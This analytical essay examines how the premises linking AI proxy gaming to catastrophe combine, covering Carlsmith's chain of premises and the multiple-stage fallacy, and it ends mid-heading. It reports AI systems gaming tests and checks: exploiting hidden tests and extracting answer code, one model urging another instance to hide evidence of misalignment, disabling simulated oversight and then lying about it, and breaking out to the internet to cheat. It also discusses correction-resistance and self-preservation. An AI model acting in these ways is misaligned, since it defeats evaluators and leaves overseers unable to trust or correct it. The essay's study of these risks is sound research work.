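# Conjunctive and disjunctive structure in the argument from proxy gaming to AI catastrophe

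## The premises between proxy gaming and catastrophe

Proxy gaming, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, happens when an AI system scores well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose. One family of arguments holds that the same tendency in much more powerful systems could lead to catastrophe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review these arguments and use "catastrophic" for globally devastating harm, or for threats to humanity's existence, autonomy or potential. Getting from a gamed test score to harm on that scale requires further premises, and the probability of the conclusion depends heavily on how those premises combine.

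In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, so METR treated neither figure as a robust measurement.

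The harm stopped at a spoiled measurement. METR's staff caught cheating and had a standard way of scoring it, the misbehaviour was fairly overt, and other evidence suggested that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR even took some comfort from the episode, on the grounds that checks good enough to expose this behaviour would probably expose worse. The comfort has limits. Incidents that OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults might simply have learned to evade detection. (OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

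Proxy gaming does not require that the system understand what its designers wanted. In an old example that Bales and colleagues retell, a program steered a boat in circles to collect points and never finished the race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a different sort of case, in which OpenAI's o3 model planned to copy a precomputed answer. Testers then asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Both cases count as proxy gaming. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly judges cheating in evaluations by whether the result violates the evaluator's intent.

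The rate of proxy gaming varies widely by model and by test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that a tracker from the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. Hamin and Edelman searched the US government's evaluation logs and found successful cheating in between 0.1% and 4.8% of them, depending on the benchmark. They call those figures lower bounds.

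### The five bridging premises

Affordances (A) are the access, tools and abilities that let a system do harm on a very large scale. The premise is true of a system that can reach, say, power grids or major cloud platforms and has the skill to do damage there, but not of a customer-service chatbot or an agent that cannot leave its test environment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for resources and opportunities in the system's surroundings, and treats permissions separately; A covers both, plus the system's own skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), citing a report from February 2026, judges current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts that in July OpenAI's models broke out onto the internet and attacked the model repository Hugging Face,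 apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The attack was far from catastrophic, but it casts some doubt on the February judgement.

Goal persistence (P) means that the system keeps pursuing the proxy across time, tasks and retraining. P is true if gaming learned on one kind of task carries over to others and survives training meant to remove it, and false if gaming is a local habit that the next update erases. The evidence from o3 points both ways. METR found gaming in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks, and in every run on one task from another suite, where the model could read the entire scoring function. That looks more like taking an opportunity than pursuing a standing goal. But asking o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. Rogero describes a case in which OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" persona and the reward turned out to favour mentions of goblins. OpenAI then trained new models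 on the resulting outputs, and the fixation spread to several of them. The quirk survived retraining, but that can be explained without assuming a goal.

Correction-resistance (R) means that the system acts to prevent people from changing it or shutting it down. For example, it might disable its monitors or copy itself elsewhere when people try to correct it. A system that lets them proceed does not satisfy R, however bad its goal. The standard reason to expect R is that a system can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, an idea that Bales and colleagues discuss as part of the Instrumental Convergence Thesis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, though the experimenters had told them to achieve their goal "at all costs", which strongly encouraged such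 behavior. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating, which is not a probability, means that some evidence supports self-preservation but that the evidence has serious gaps.

Unlike R, which concerns the AI's conduct, failed fixing (F) means that people's own repairs fail whatever the AI does. It is true if the fault goes unnoticed, if a patch only moves the gaming elsewhere, or if nobody will pay for the repair, and false if ordinary engineering finds the fault and removes it. METR describes one way a patch can move the gaming elsewhere. If developers penalise every hack that a monitor detects, training also rewards hacks that the monitor misses. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which examined coding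 models on twenty tasks, concludes, however, that the reward hacking users once reported in Claude models has been resolved in recent ones, though "resolved" is probably too strong. An audit by the coding company Cursor, which Rogero cites, judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on one benchmark retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one, and the later Opus 5.5 still shows 11% on CheatBench. But 11% was the lowest rate on CheatBench, which shows that repair is at least partly possible.

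Irreversibility (I) is the premise that no later effort could restore what was lost. Human extinction would clearly satisfy it. The premise is false if people could recover, even if recovery were slow and required enormous sacrifice.

### "And", "or" and conditional probability

Suppose a cellar floods only when heavy rain falls and the electric pump is out of action. This structure is conjunctive because both conditions must hold. Heavy rain falls on 10% of nights and the pump is out on 5%. If the two are independent, the chance of a flood on a given night is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one night in 200.

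But the pump runs on mains electricity, and storms bring down power lines. Say that on nights of heavy rain the pump is out 30% of the time. That 30% is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, written P(pump out | rain). (P before a bracket always means "probability of"; P alone is goal persistence.) The general rule for "and" uses it:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

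The chance of a flood is then 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, six times the first answer, even though rain is no more common and the pump is no less reliable overall. One can multiply the plain probabilities P(X) and P(Y) only when the two events are independent, meaning that learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, so that P(Y|X) = P(Y).

Now add a water pipe that bursts on 1% of nights, whatever the weather, and floods the cellar by itself. The structure has become disjunctive at the top: rain with a dead pump, or a burst pipe. The rule for "or" adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap, so as not to count it twice:

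P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

This gives 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.0003, or just under 4%. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* makes the general point that a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part, and a disjunction is never less probable than its most probable part.

Independence of events is easy to confuse with independence of evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, where opinions are independent in the evidential sense if they are based on non-overlapping information. A weather forecast and an electrician's report on the pump are independent in this sense, even though rain and pump failure are strongly dependent. Similarly, two unrelated experiments, one on goal persistence and one on correction-resistance, would not show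 whether P and R are independent.

### Three answers about how the premises combine

One answer is that all five premises (A, P, R, F and I) must hold. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI likewise requires all six of its own premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that capability is not sufficient without a propensity to use it against human intentions. If so, a critic needs to defeat only one premise to defeat the argument.

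Another answer is to keep the "and" but argue that the premises tend to be true together. A system skilled enough to damage infrastructure is plausibly also better at evading its monitors, so evidence for A should raise the probability of R. Researchers have barely begun to measure whether it does, and by how much. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies across eight properties, one property at a time, and they list as a limitation that they have no formal model of how the properties act jointly.

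Alternatively, some premises can replace others. People might fail to correct a dangerous system because it thwarts them (R) or because nobody noticed the fault (F), in which case the system wouldn't need to resist correction. The structure would then be A and P and (R or F) and I, which engineers would draw as a fault tree. According to EA Forum, Nate Soares goes further and treats the whole risk as disjunctive, with several conditions that could each cause an existential catastrophe.

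These answers are compatible, though people sometimes argue as if they had to choose among them. In the cellar example, rain and pump failure were both required on one route, they tended to occur together, and a burst pipe could replace the pair. The premises about AI can combine in the same way. Suppose that A and P hold, that R and F each then have a probability of 0.5, and that any resistance succeeds. The table gives the probability of getting past the correction stage under four further assumptions.

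| | R and F independent | F has probability 0.8 if R holds |
|---|---|---|
| Both required (R and F) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Either suffices (R or F) | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Dependence raises the result in the upper row. It lowers the result in the lower row, because when two routes usually open together, at least one is less likely to open than if they were independent. We therefore need to know the argument's structure to tell whether correlation between the premises makes catastrophe more or less likely.

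These round numbers, like those in the worked examples that follow, are illustrations, not estimates. All the probabilities assume a capable, deployed AI system that games its proxy. Rates of cheating vary between models, but they bear on the separate question of how likely anyone is to build and deploy such a system, so they don't enter these calculations.

### What is true by definition

Parts of the five premises follow from what writers mean by "catastrophe" or "loss of control". It makes less sense to assign a probability to those parts than to a claim about the world.

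Irreversibility is the plainest example. If a writer counts only permanent harm as a catastrophe, the definition makes I a requirement, and no other premise can take its place. How often the harm would be permanent, given the other premises, remains an open question. Definitions differ in how much irreversibility they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole taxonomy on the difference between those two, since only "impossible" is strictly irreversible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats irreversibility as a matter of degree and grades events by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. The definition from Bales and colleagues seems to include a global disaster from which humanity later recovered. Two people may therefore give different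 probabilities of catastrophe only because they disagree about whether I belongs in the product.

A is also partly definitional, because harm on a vast scale implies something with the power to cause it. Whether a particular proxy-gaming system will have that power is a factual matter. For R, the definition can mislead. Uuk and colleagues study only active loss of control, in which systems resist human oversight. They exclude the passive kind, in which people hand over decisions until effective oversight becomes impractical. That is a sensible way to narrow a study, but every scenario left in it contains R, so it cannot show that a catastrophe needs R.

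## How a chain of required premises is multiplied

Suppose that a catastrophe needs all five premises and nothing else. Its probability is then the probability that the premises hold together, and the rule for "and" extends to a chain of any length. For three claims X, Y and Z:

P(X and Y and Z) = P(X) × P(Y|X) × P(Z|X and Y)

This is the chain rule. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X). Putting that definition into the right-hand side gives

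P(X) × [P(X and Y) / P(X)] × [P(X and Y and Z) / P(X and Y)]

and everything cancels except P(X and Y and Z). The rule is therefore exact. It does not assume independence, because every factor after P(X) already takes the earlier claims as true.

The chance of drawing four aces in a row from a shuffled pack, without putting any back, is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or one in 270,725. Using 4/52 for every draw ignores the fact that each ace drawn leaves fewer in the pack, and gives one in 28,561, which is more than nine times too high. Ignoring dependence can also make the answer too low, as it did with the flooded cellar. The chain rule gives the right answer in both cases, provided that each later factor is conditional on the earlier events.

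### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the rule to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power against human intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It gives six premises and a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises' short names below are not Carlsmith's.

*Feasibility* (65%) is the premise that it becomes possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion, and they make and carry out plans using a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power over people would achieve. He takes the 65% from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report.

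The *incentives* premise, assigned 80%, is that there are strong incentives to build such systems. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, perhaps because collections of specialised systems do the same work.

The *Difficulty* premise (40%) is that it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they receive after deployment, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gives an example involving proxy gaming in a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, in which a system is trained to earn ten out of ten from a human judge. A high mark is a decent proxy for good behaviour now, but a much more capable system might get it by deceiving or manipulating the judge.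 He puts the probability below 50% partly because training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance.

Carlsmith assigns 65% to the *damage* premise, that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks this is much more likely given the premises about incentives and difficulty, since less responsible developers will probably deploy risky systems and pressure the rest to follow. But he also expects early warnings, and companies and governments have good reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale.

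*Disempowerment* (40%). The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. This is a very large step from a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He doubts that such damage would inevitably lead to disempowerment, although a world that had suffered it would already be in serious trouble.

The *Catastrophe* premise (95%) is that the disempowerment drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This is largely a moral judgement, and Carlsmith says he has not thought about it very much.

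The table multiplies the six figures in turn and gives the nearest equivalents among the five bridging premises.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Running product | Nearest bridging premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | A (ability) |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | none |
| Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | P, part of F |
| Damage | 65% | 13.5% | A (access), P, R, part of F |
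| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | R, F, I |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | none (what counts as a catastrophe) |

The match is loose. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a similar table pairing Carlsmith's premises with its own claims, and it also warns that the two lists are closely related but not identical. Correction-resistance is not a separate premise in Carlsmith's list because he treats avoiding shutdown as one form of power-seeking. Failed fixing appears in three places: developers may miss the fault before deployment, people may respond inadequately to early warnings, and later attempts at correction may fall short. Under disempowerment, he also considers both people who cannot correct a system and people who are unwilling to accept the losses that correcting it would involve. A single premise in a conjunctive list can therefore contain an "or", and his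 numbers don't directly give a value for R or F.

Feasibility and incentives mostly concern whether anyone will build such systems. The calculations for the five bridging premises assume a capable, deployed system, so the fairer comparison leaves out feasibility and incentives. Multiplying the other four probabilities gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%.

Carlsmith later raised his total to somewhere above 10%. In the talk he said that he had become more worried, especially about the four premises from incentives to disempowerment, though he had not settled on new figures. A May 2022 note in the report gives the same estimate, and Carlsmith repeats "greater than 10%" in a shorter version written for an Oxford University Press volume. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the four premises he was especially worried about is enough to double the total, since 0.65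 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 is 10.4%.

This sensitivity is a weakness of the number. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Superforecasters who later considered the same premises arrived at a lower total. Carlsmith also had more general doubts, because detailed visions of the future like this one usually seem to him to turn out wrong, and because he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it.

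### The length of the chain

Six premises can each be more likely than not and still be unlikely to all be true. If Carlsmith's six premises had equal probabilities, each would need to be only about 61% likely to give a total of 5.1%. The next table shows how fast the product falls as premises are added at a constant conditional probability.

| Number of premises | Each at 50% | Each at 80% | Each at 90% |
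|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

Raising the probability of each of five premises from 50% to 90% makes the conclusion about nineteen times as probable. For the conclusion to reach 50%, each premise needs a probability of about 87% if there are five and about 93% if there are ten.

Multiplying the premises gives the right answer if each one is really required and the probabilities are right. A rocket launch that needs ten systems to work, each 90% reliable given that the others have worked, will fail about two times in three. But the answer can come out too low when people give moderate probabilities out of habit. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to assign a very high probability to any premise, so that each premise they add lowers the answer. In the talk he adds that the number of premises can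 be arbitrary. This problem is part of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith replies that someone who compresses an argument into one or two premises, or forecasts the conclusion directly, can overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. He also points out that a bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. I find this a persuasive defence of writing the premises out, but it doesn't show that the probabilities assigned to them are accurate.

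### Splitting and reordering

If the conditional probabilities are coherent, neither the number of steps nor their order changes the product. For example, if there are 100 equally likely futures, affordances (A) might hold in 50 of them, goal persistence (P) in 40, and both in 30. Starting with A gives 50/100 × 30/50 = 0.30, and starting with P gives 40/100 × 30/40 = 0.30. A can also be split into skill, which the system has in 80 futures, and access, which it also has in 50 of those 80. The chain then has three steps, and the product is still 80/100 × 50/80 × 30/50 = 0.30.

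Someone who answers "50%" to every question would get a product of 25% for the two steps A and P. Splitting A into skill and access lowers the product to 12.5%. The probability has halved although no fact about AI has changed, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Skill and access are each easier to satisfy than both together, so coherent probabilities for them would have been higher.

Incoherence of this kind has a price in betting. Say a forecaster puts 50% on X, 50% on Y given X, but only 10% on both, and will buy or sell one-dollar tickets at those prices. A trader makes three deals:

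- buy a ticket on "X and Y" for 10 cents;
- sell half a ticket on X for 25 cents;
- sell a ticket on "Y if X" for 50 cents, with a refund if X is false.

The trader gains 15 cents whether X is false, X is true and Y is false, or both are true. This profit equals the gap between the 25% that the chain rule requires and the 10% that the forecaster gave.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test for AI forecasters. They asked models for each probability in chains of two and three events, then for the probability of the whole conjunction, and measured the mismatch by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. On some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, consistency and forecasting accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 across the models. But when they built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies,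 its accuracy did not improve.

A mismatch between a direct estimate and the one implied by a breakdown also doesn't show which of the two to change. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared language models' direct probabilities with those implied by breaking the question down. Within every model, answers with a large mismatch had two to five times the error of coherent ones, but whether the direct answer or the breakdown was more reliable depended on the model.

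Carlsmith ran a check of this sort on himself. In an appendix he reduces the argument to three premises: feasibility (65%), difficulty (35%), and disempowerment on a catastrophic scale (20%). He lowers difficulty from 40% to 35% because the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives. He reports about 5% for both versions, which is reassuring, but the unrounded figures are not quite coherent. The shorter version assumes less, so its probability cannot be lower than that of the longer one, yet its product is 4.55% and the longer version's is 5.14%. Raising the 20% to about 23% would remove the discrepancy. Carlsmith holds these numbers lightly, so a gap of this size hardly matters. He concedes that the exercise may not remove much bias, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

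In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the three premises in his chain probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Both men multiplied correctly, so the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from what they believe about AI.

People can also go wrong by judging a later premise without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith warns that they may find it hard to imagine having learned this, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He put the probability of disempowerment by this route at about 5% as of 2021, but at 40% given that misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who mistakenly used the 5% in the chain would get a final answer of 0.7%.

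The wording of the premises matters for the same reason. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims and notes the change. This change is harmless in an argument without probabilities, but Carlsmith's percentages apply to the original conditional premises, not to the restated ones.

### Why the product is a lower bound

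The premises of an argument can all be necessary for the argument without being necessary for its conclusion. Catastrophes divide into those in which every premise is true and those in which at least one is false:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all premises true) + P(catastrophe and some premise false)

When the premises together guarantee a catastrophe, the chain-rule product equals the first term. The second term can't be negative, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

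Carlsmith accepts this about his own estimate. Developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident, even though deploying it did not look attractive. Systems that fall short of his APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". He still thinks his premises capture most of what matters, and would be far less worried if he learned that one of them was false. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, calls the 5% a lower bound because the six claims add a fair number of assumptions.

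Even the adjusted figure leaves out AI catastrophes after 2070, those in which AI gives the wrong people power, and those that misaligned systems cause without seeking power.

When the product of the premises is low, at least one premise fails in most futures, so even a modest chance of catastrophe in those futures can add more to the total than the product does. If the product is 5%, for example, a 10% chance of catastrophe in the other 95% of futures would add 9.5 percentage points, for a total of 14.5%. Carlsmith's adjustment implies a chance of only 1% or 2% in those futures, so the case for a low total depends on that judgement as well as on the six premises.

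The EA Forum lists Carlsmith's model as conjunctive. This is true of the scenario he models, but not of power-seeking catastrophes in general, since he allows for other routes to them.

The bound also depends on the inputs. If Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is much too high, the true probability of catastrophe could be well below 5%. But someone who accepts all six of his figures cannot consistently give catastrophe a lower probability than their product.

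### The five premises at even odds

For the bridging premises, the chain is:

P(A) × P(P|A) × P(R|A and P) × P(F|A, P and R) × P(I|A, P, R and F)

With 50% for each factor, the product is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Even odds on each premise, which may look neutral, together imply nearly 97% confidence that at least one premise will fail. They are also hard to interpret. The 50% for irreversibility, for example, applies only to cases in which a powerful system has kept pursuing its proxy and resisted correction, and people's own repairs have failed, so it is not an estimate of how often technological accidents in general are permanent.

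Calling every premise necessary helps a critic a great deal. If the five premises are sufficient for catastrophe but not necessary, their product of 3.1% is only a lower bound on the total probability of catastrophe, which could still be 30%. If they are also necessary, the total is exactly 3.1%, and the critic can focus on whichever premise looks weakest. Lowering the probability of correction-resistance from 50% to 10% reduces the product to 0.6%, and the total can't exceed 10% even if the other four premises are certain.

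But showing that a premise is necessary takes a separate argument. Evidence that AI systems rarely resist correction would support a low value for R, but it wouldn't show that a catastrophe requires R. If failed fixing is enough for a catastrophe without R, then removing R and leaving the other four premises at 50% doubles the result to 6.25%.

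## The charge that listing many stages makes any event look unlikely

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. These were the crowded early months of the campaign, a period of closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2%. The Independent still cited that figure against him when he turned to forecasting the general election.

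By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. If each of the remaining two had been a coin flip, his chance of nomination would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky used this case to define the multiple-stage fallacy: listing many stages on the way to an event, giving each a moderate probability, and trusting the small product. Almost any event can be divided into stages, so this procedure can make almost anything look unlikely, including events that later happen. Carlsmith's six premises and the five bridging premises have the same structure as Silver's six stages.

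### Three sources of error

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, jefftk, 2016) reproduces Yudkowsky's three-part diagnosis. One part is that people don't condition enough on the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined Trump entering the spring contests as the candidate Silver took him to be that August, rather than as the much stronger candidate who would have had to win all winter. Remembering to condition only partly helps, because people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

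People also overlook alternative routes to an event, which the product of the stage probabilities leaves out. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much to Silver's forecast, although Trump did have two routes to the nomination at the end. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday’s primaries*, reported that bettors gave Trump a 64% chance of winning on the convention's first ballot and a further 16% chance at a contested convention. A forecaster who made a first-ballot majority a required stage would have missed a fifth of Trump's total chance.

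The remaining component is the reluctance to use probabilities near 0 and 1, which gives a motivated sceptic a reason to add stages. To match the market in late March, a forecaster had to assign about 80% to collecting enough delegates and 90% to then surviving the convention. Those figures sound rash, especially to people who know the research showing that things called 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. But a forecaster who refuses on principle to use such figures will underestimate the probability of any long series of stages in which the later ones really are that likely given the earlier ones.

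### What the Trump case proves

Suppose the bettors were right and Trump's chance of passing the last two stages together was 75%. If his chance at each of the first four was 50%, as Silver supposed, the total should have been 4.7% instead of 1.6%. That is a threefold error, but Trump would still have been a long shot. A total of 2% is even compatible with the market price if his chance at each of the first four stages was about 40%. So the March price is evidence against giving the *last* two stages 50% each, but much weaker evidence about whether 2% was a reasonable forecast in August.

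The price is also a shaky standard. It reflected everything bettors had learned by March, including how Trump had won and who still opposed him, whereas the forecast needed an average over all the ways he might have passed four stages. The price moved a lot, too. *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016) reported that his chance on the PredictIt market fell from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April. That day, bettors on another market, Betfair, gave him a 56% chance of the nomination and put the chance that the convention would need several ballots at 63%. According to Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016), Silver objected that these prices made little sense together. They implied that Trump would win roughly 30% of contested conventions even if he was certain to win every uncontested one.

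Silver raised his estimates for the later stages as Trump survived the earlier ones. Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016) reports that in late January, just before the first votes, he put Trump's chance of the nomination at 12% or 13%. A 50% chance at each of the four remaining stages would have given 6%, so his estimate implied about 60% for each. In December, however, he had still written that the hardest hurdles were yet to come, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*.

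The nomination can't refute the 2% estimate either, though it is evidence against it. If a forecaster's 2% estimates are accurate, about one in fifty of those events will happen, and some of them will be famous. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) discusses a suggestion that the starting estimate should have been 10% to 12%. Trump's nomination was six times as probable on a forecast of 12% as on one of 2%, so it should multiply anyone's odds in favour of the higher forecast over the lower one by six.

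Silver later admitted that he had been overconfident. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*, he mainly faulted his early figures for being educated guesses rather than the output of a statistical model. He also thought there were too few past nominations to justify so low a number. A forecaster could make both mistakes without listing any stages.

### Kaufman's reply

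Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" instance of the fallacy, and Kaufman answered him point by point.

He had made his probabilities conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, and had said so in a footnote. His probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business, for example, covered only futures in which society had not already collapsed. He considered one main route because he thought the others negligible. He gave physical revival without scanning and simulating the brain less than 0.1%, since the chemicals used in freezing are toxic. As for motive, he had wanted cryonics to work and had set in advance the probability at which he would sign up. But he conceded that it is hard to update fully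 on a surprise one has only imagined, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone came to a 75% chance of failure. That was clearly padding, which he says he had removed by the time Yudkowsky criticised the later version.

Kaufman also argued that two examples can't show whether the method does more harm than good. People who run websites routinely use it to estimate how many visitors will buy something, by estimating the share who get past each step and multiplying. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. The comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because a business can measure its conditional probabilities by counting the visitors who reach the payment page and the share of those who pay. Neither a weak imagination nor a dislike of extreme numbers can distort those measurements. Nobody has counted the AI systems that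 kept a bad goal through retraining, let alone the share of those that then resisted correction. Experiments are needed to find out whether splitting a question helps people who have to guess the parts.

Others defend the method on the simpler ground that the chain rule is exact, so any error lies in the inputs or in treating the probability of one route as the total probability. This is correct, so a critic who invokes the "multiple-stage fallacy" has to say which probability is wrong or which route is missing. But the defence doesn't show that any particular estimate is right, since Yudkowsky's claim was always that people choose the inputs badly.

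### Soares, Carlsmith and the choice of side

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares made this charge against Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* required steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of this habit.

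Carlsmith's six probabilities, which range from 40% to 95%, don't fit that explanation very well. The habit should also have made his three-premise estimate about eight times as high as his six-premise one, but the two nearly agree. That agreement is weak evidence, though, because he was already used to the longer version.

Soares also tried the experiment on himself. His figures for the three-premise version had given 77%, and he guessed that the six-premise version would come out lower. He then chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The longer list assumes hardly anything more on his view, since he was certain of the added premise about incentives. He took the gap as a sign that even he had not fully allowed for the fallacy. Part of it probably comes from rounding. Soares worked to the nearest 5%, so he couldn't choose the 97.5% or so that each of two steps needs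 if they are to multiply to 95%. Rounding both down to 95% lowers the product slightly, as a reluctance to go near 100% would.

His more interesting complaint is about which outcome is treated as a conjunction. Carlsmith had checked his estimate by also stating the argument positively, as a list of ways in which things might go well. Any one of those would be enough, so they were joined by "or". If six such ways each have even odds, there is a 63 in 64 chance that at least one comes true, which leaves the same 1.6% for catastrophe. If survival instead required six things, each with even odds, the chance of catastrophe would be 98.4%. Listing stages and multiplying their odds can therefore support either extreme, and Soares feared that Carlsmith's answer was low because he had treated catastrophe as the conjunction. He argued that the proper check is to compare a conjunctive account of catastrophe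 with a conjunctive account of survival.

Carlsmith replied that the choice isn't arbitrary, because arguments have a true degree of conjunctiveness that a good formulation captures. For example, the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery, requires three unlikely events, so one should multiply their probabilities. No rewording turns it into a claim with three chances of being true. Carlsmith said he included the positive version mainly to correct a different bias, the feeling that it is virtuous to be sceptical and so to give any claim a low probability. Soares was still right that this version could not have detected the bias that worried him.

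In the same reply, Carlsmith proposes a remedy for the failure to condition. If some underlying fact would make several premises true together, that fact should be made a premise. In Silver's case, the fact might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner. The forecaster would multiply the probability of that fact by Trump's chance of winning if it was true, then add the probability that he was not such a campaigner and won anyway. The argument then contains an "or", and the forecaster doesn't have to remember to adjust six separate probabilities for an unstated fact.

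For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for a shared cause included a sudden jump in capabilities and general incompetence in governments and institutions. He was less sure that the main premises share a cause of this kind. How hard it is to align AI seems to have little to do with how soon it arrives or how well society responds. The reliability of the people arguing could still link those premises, since if Yudkowsky is right about one of them, he is more likely to be right about the others.

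Both men allowed for routes to catastrophe outside Carlsmith's premises, though Carlsmith doubted that these account for anything like half of the total risk. He also rejected the suggestion that he had added stages to lower the final probability. Even the bare intuitive argument has two stages, that AI arrives and that we all die as a result, and he thought three was close to the minimum.

After Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature, much of his remaining disagreement with Carlsmith was about AI. He thinks that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because the range of ability between the two is narrow. If so, Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment given such damage is far too low. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a revision. Doubling that figure to 80% would raise his total from 5% to about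 10%. The reason for this change is a claim about what dangerous AI systems would be able to do, although it also raises a conditional probability late in the chain, as a correction for the multiple-stage fallacy would.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

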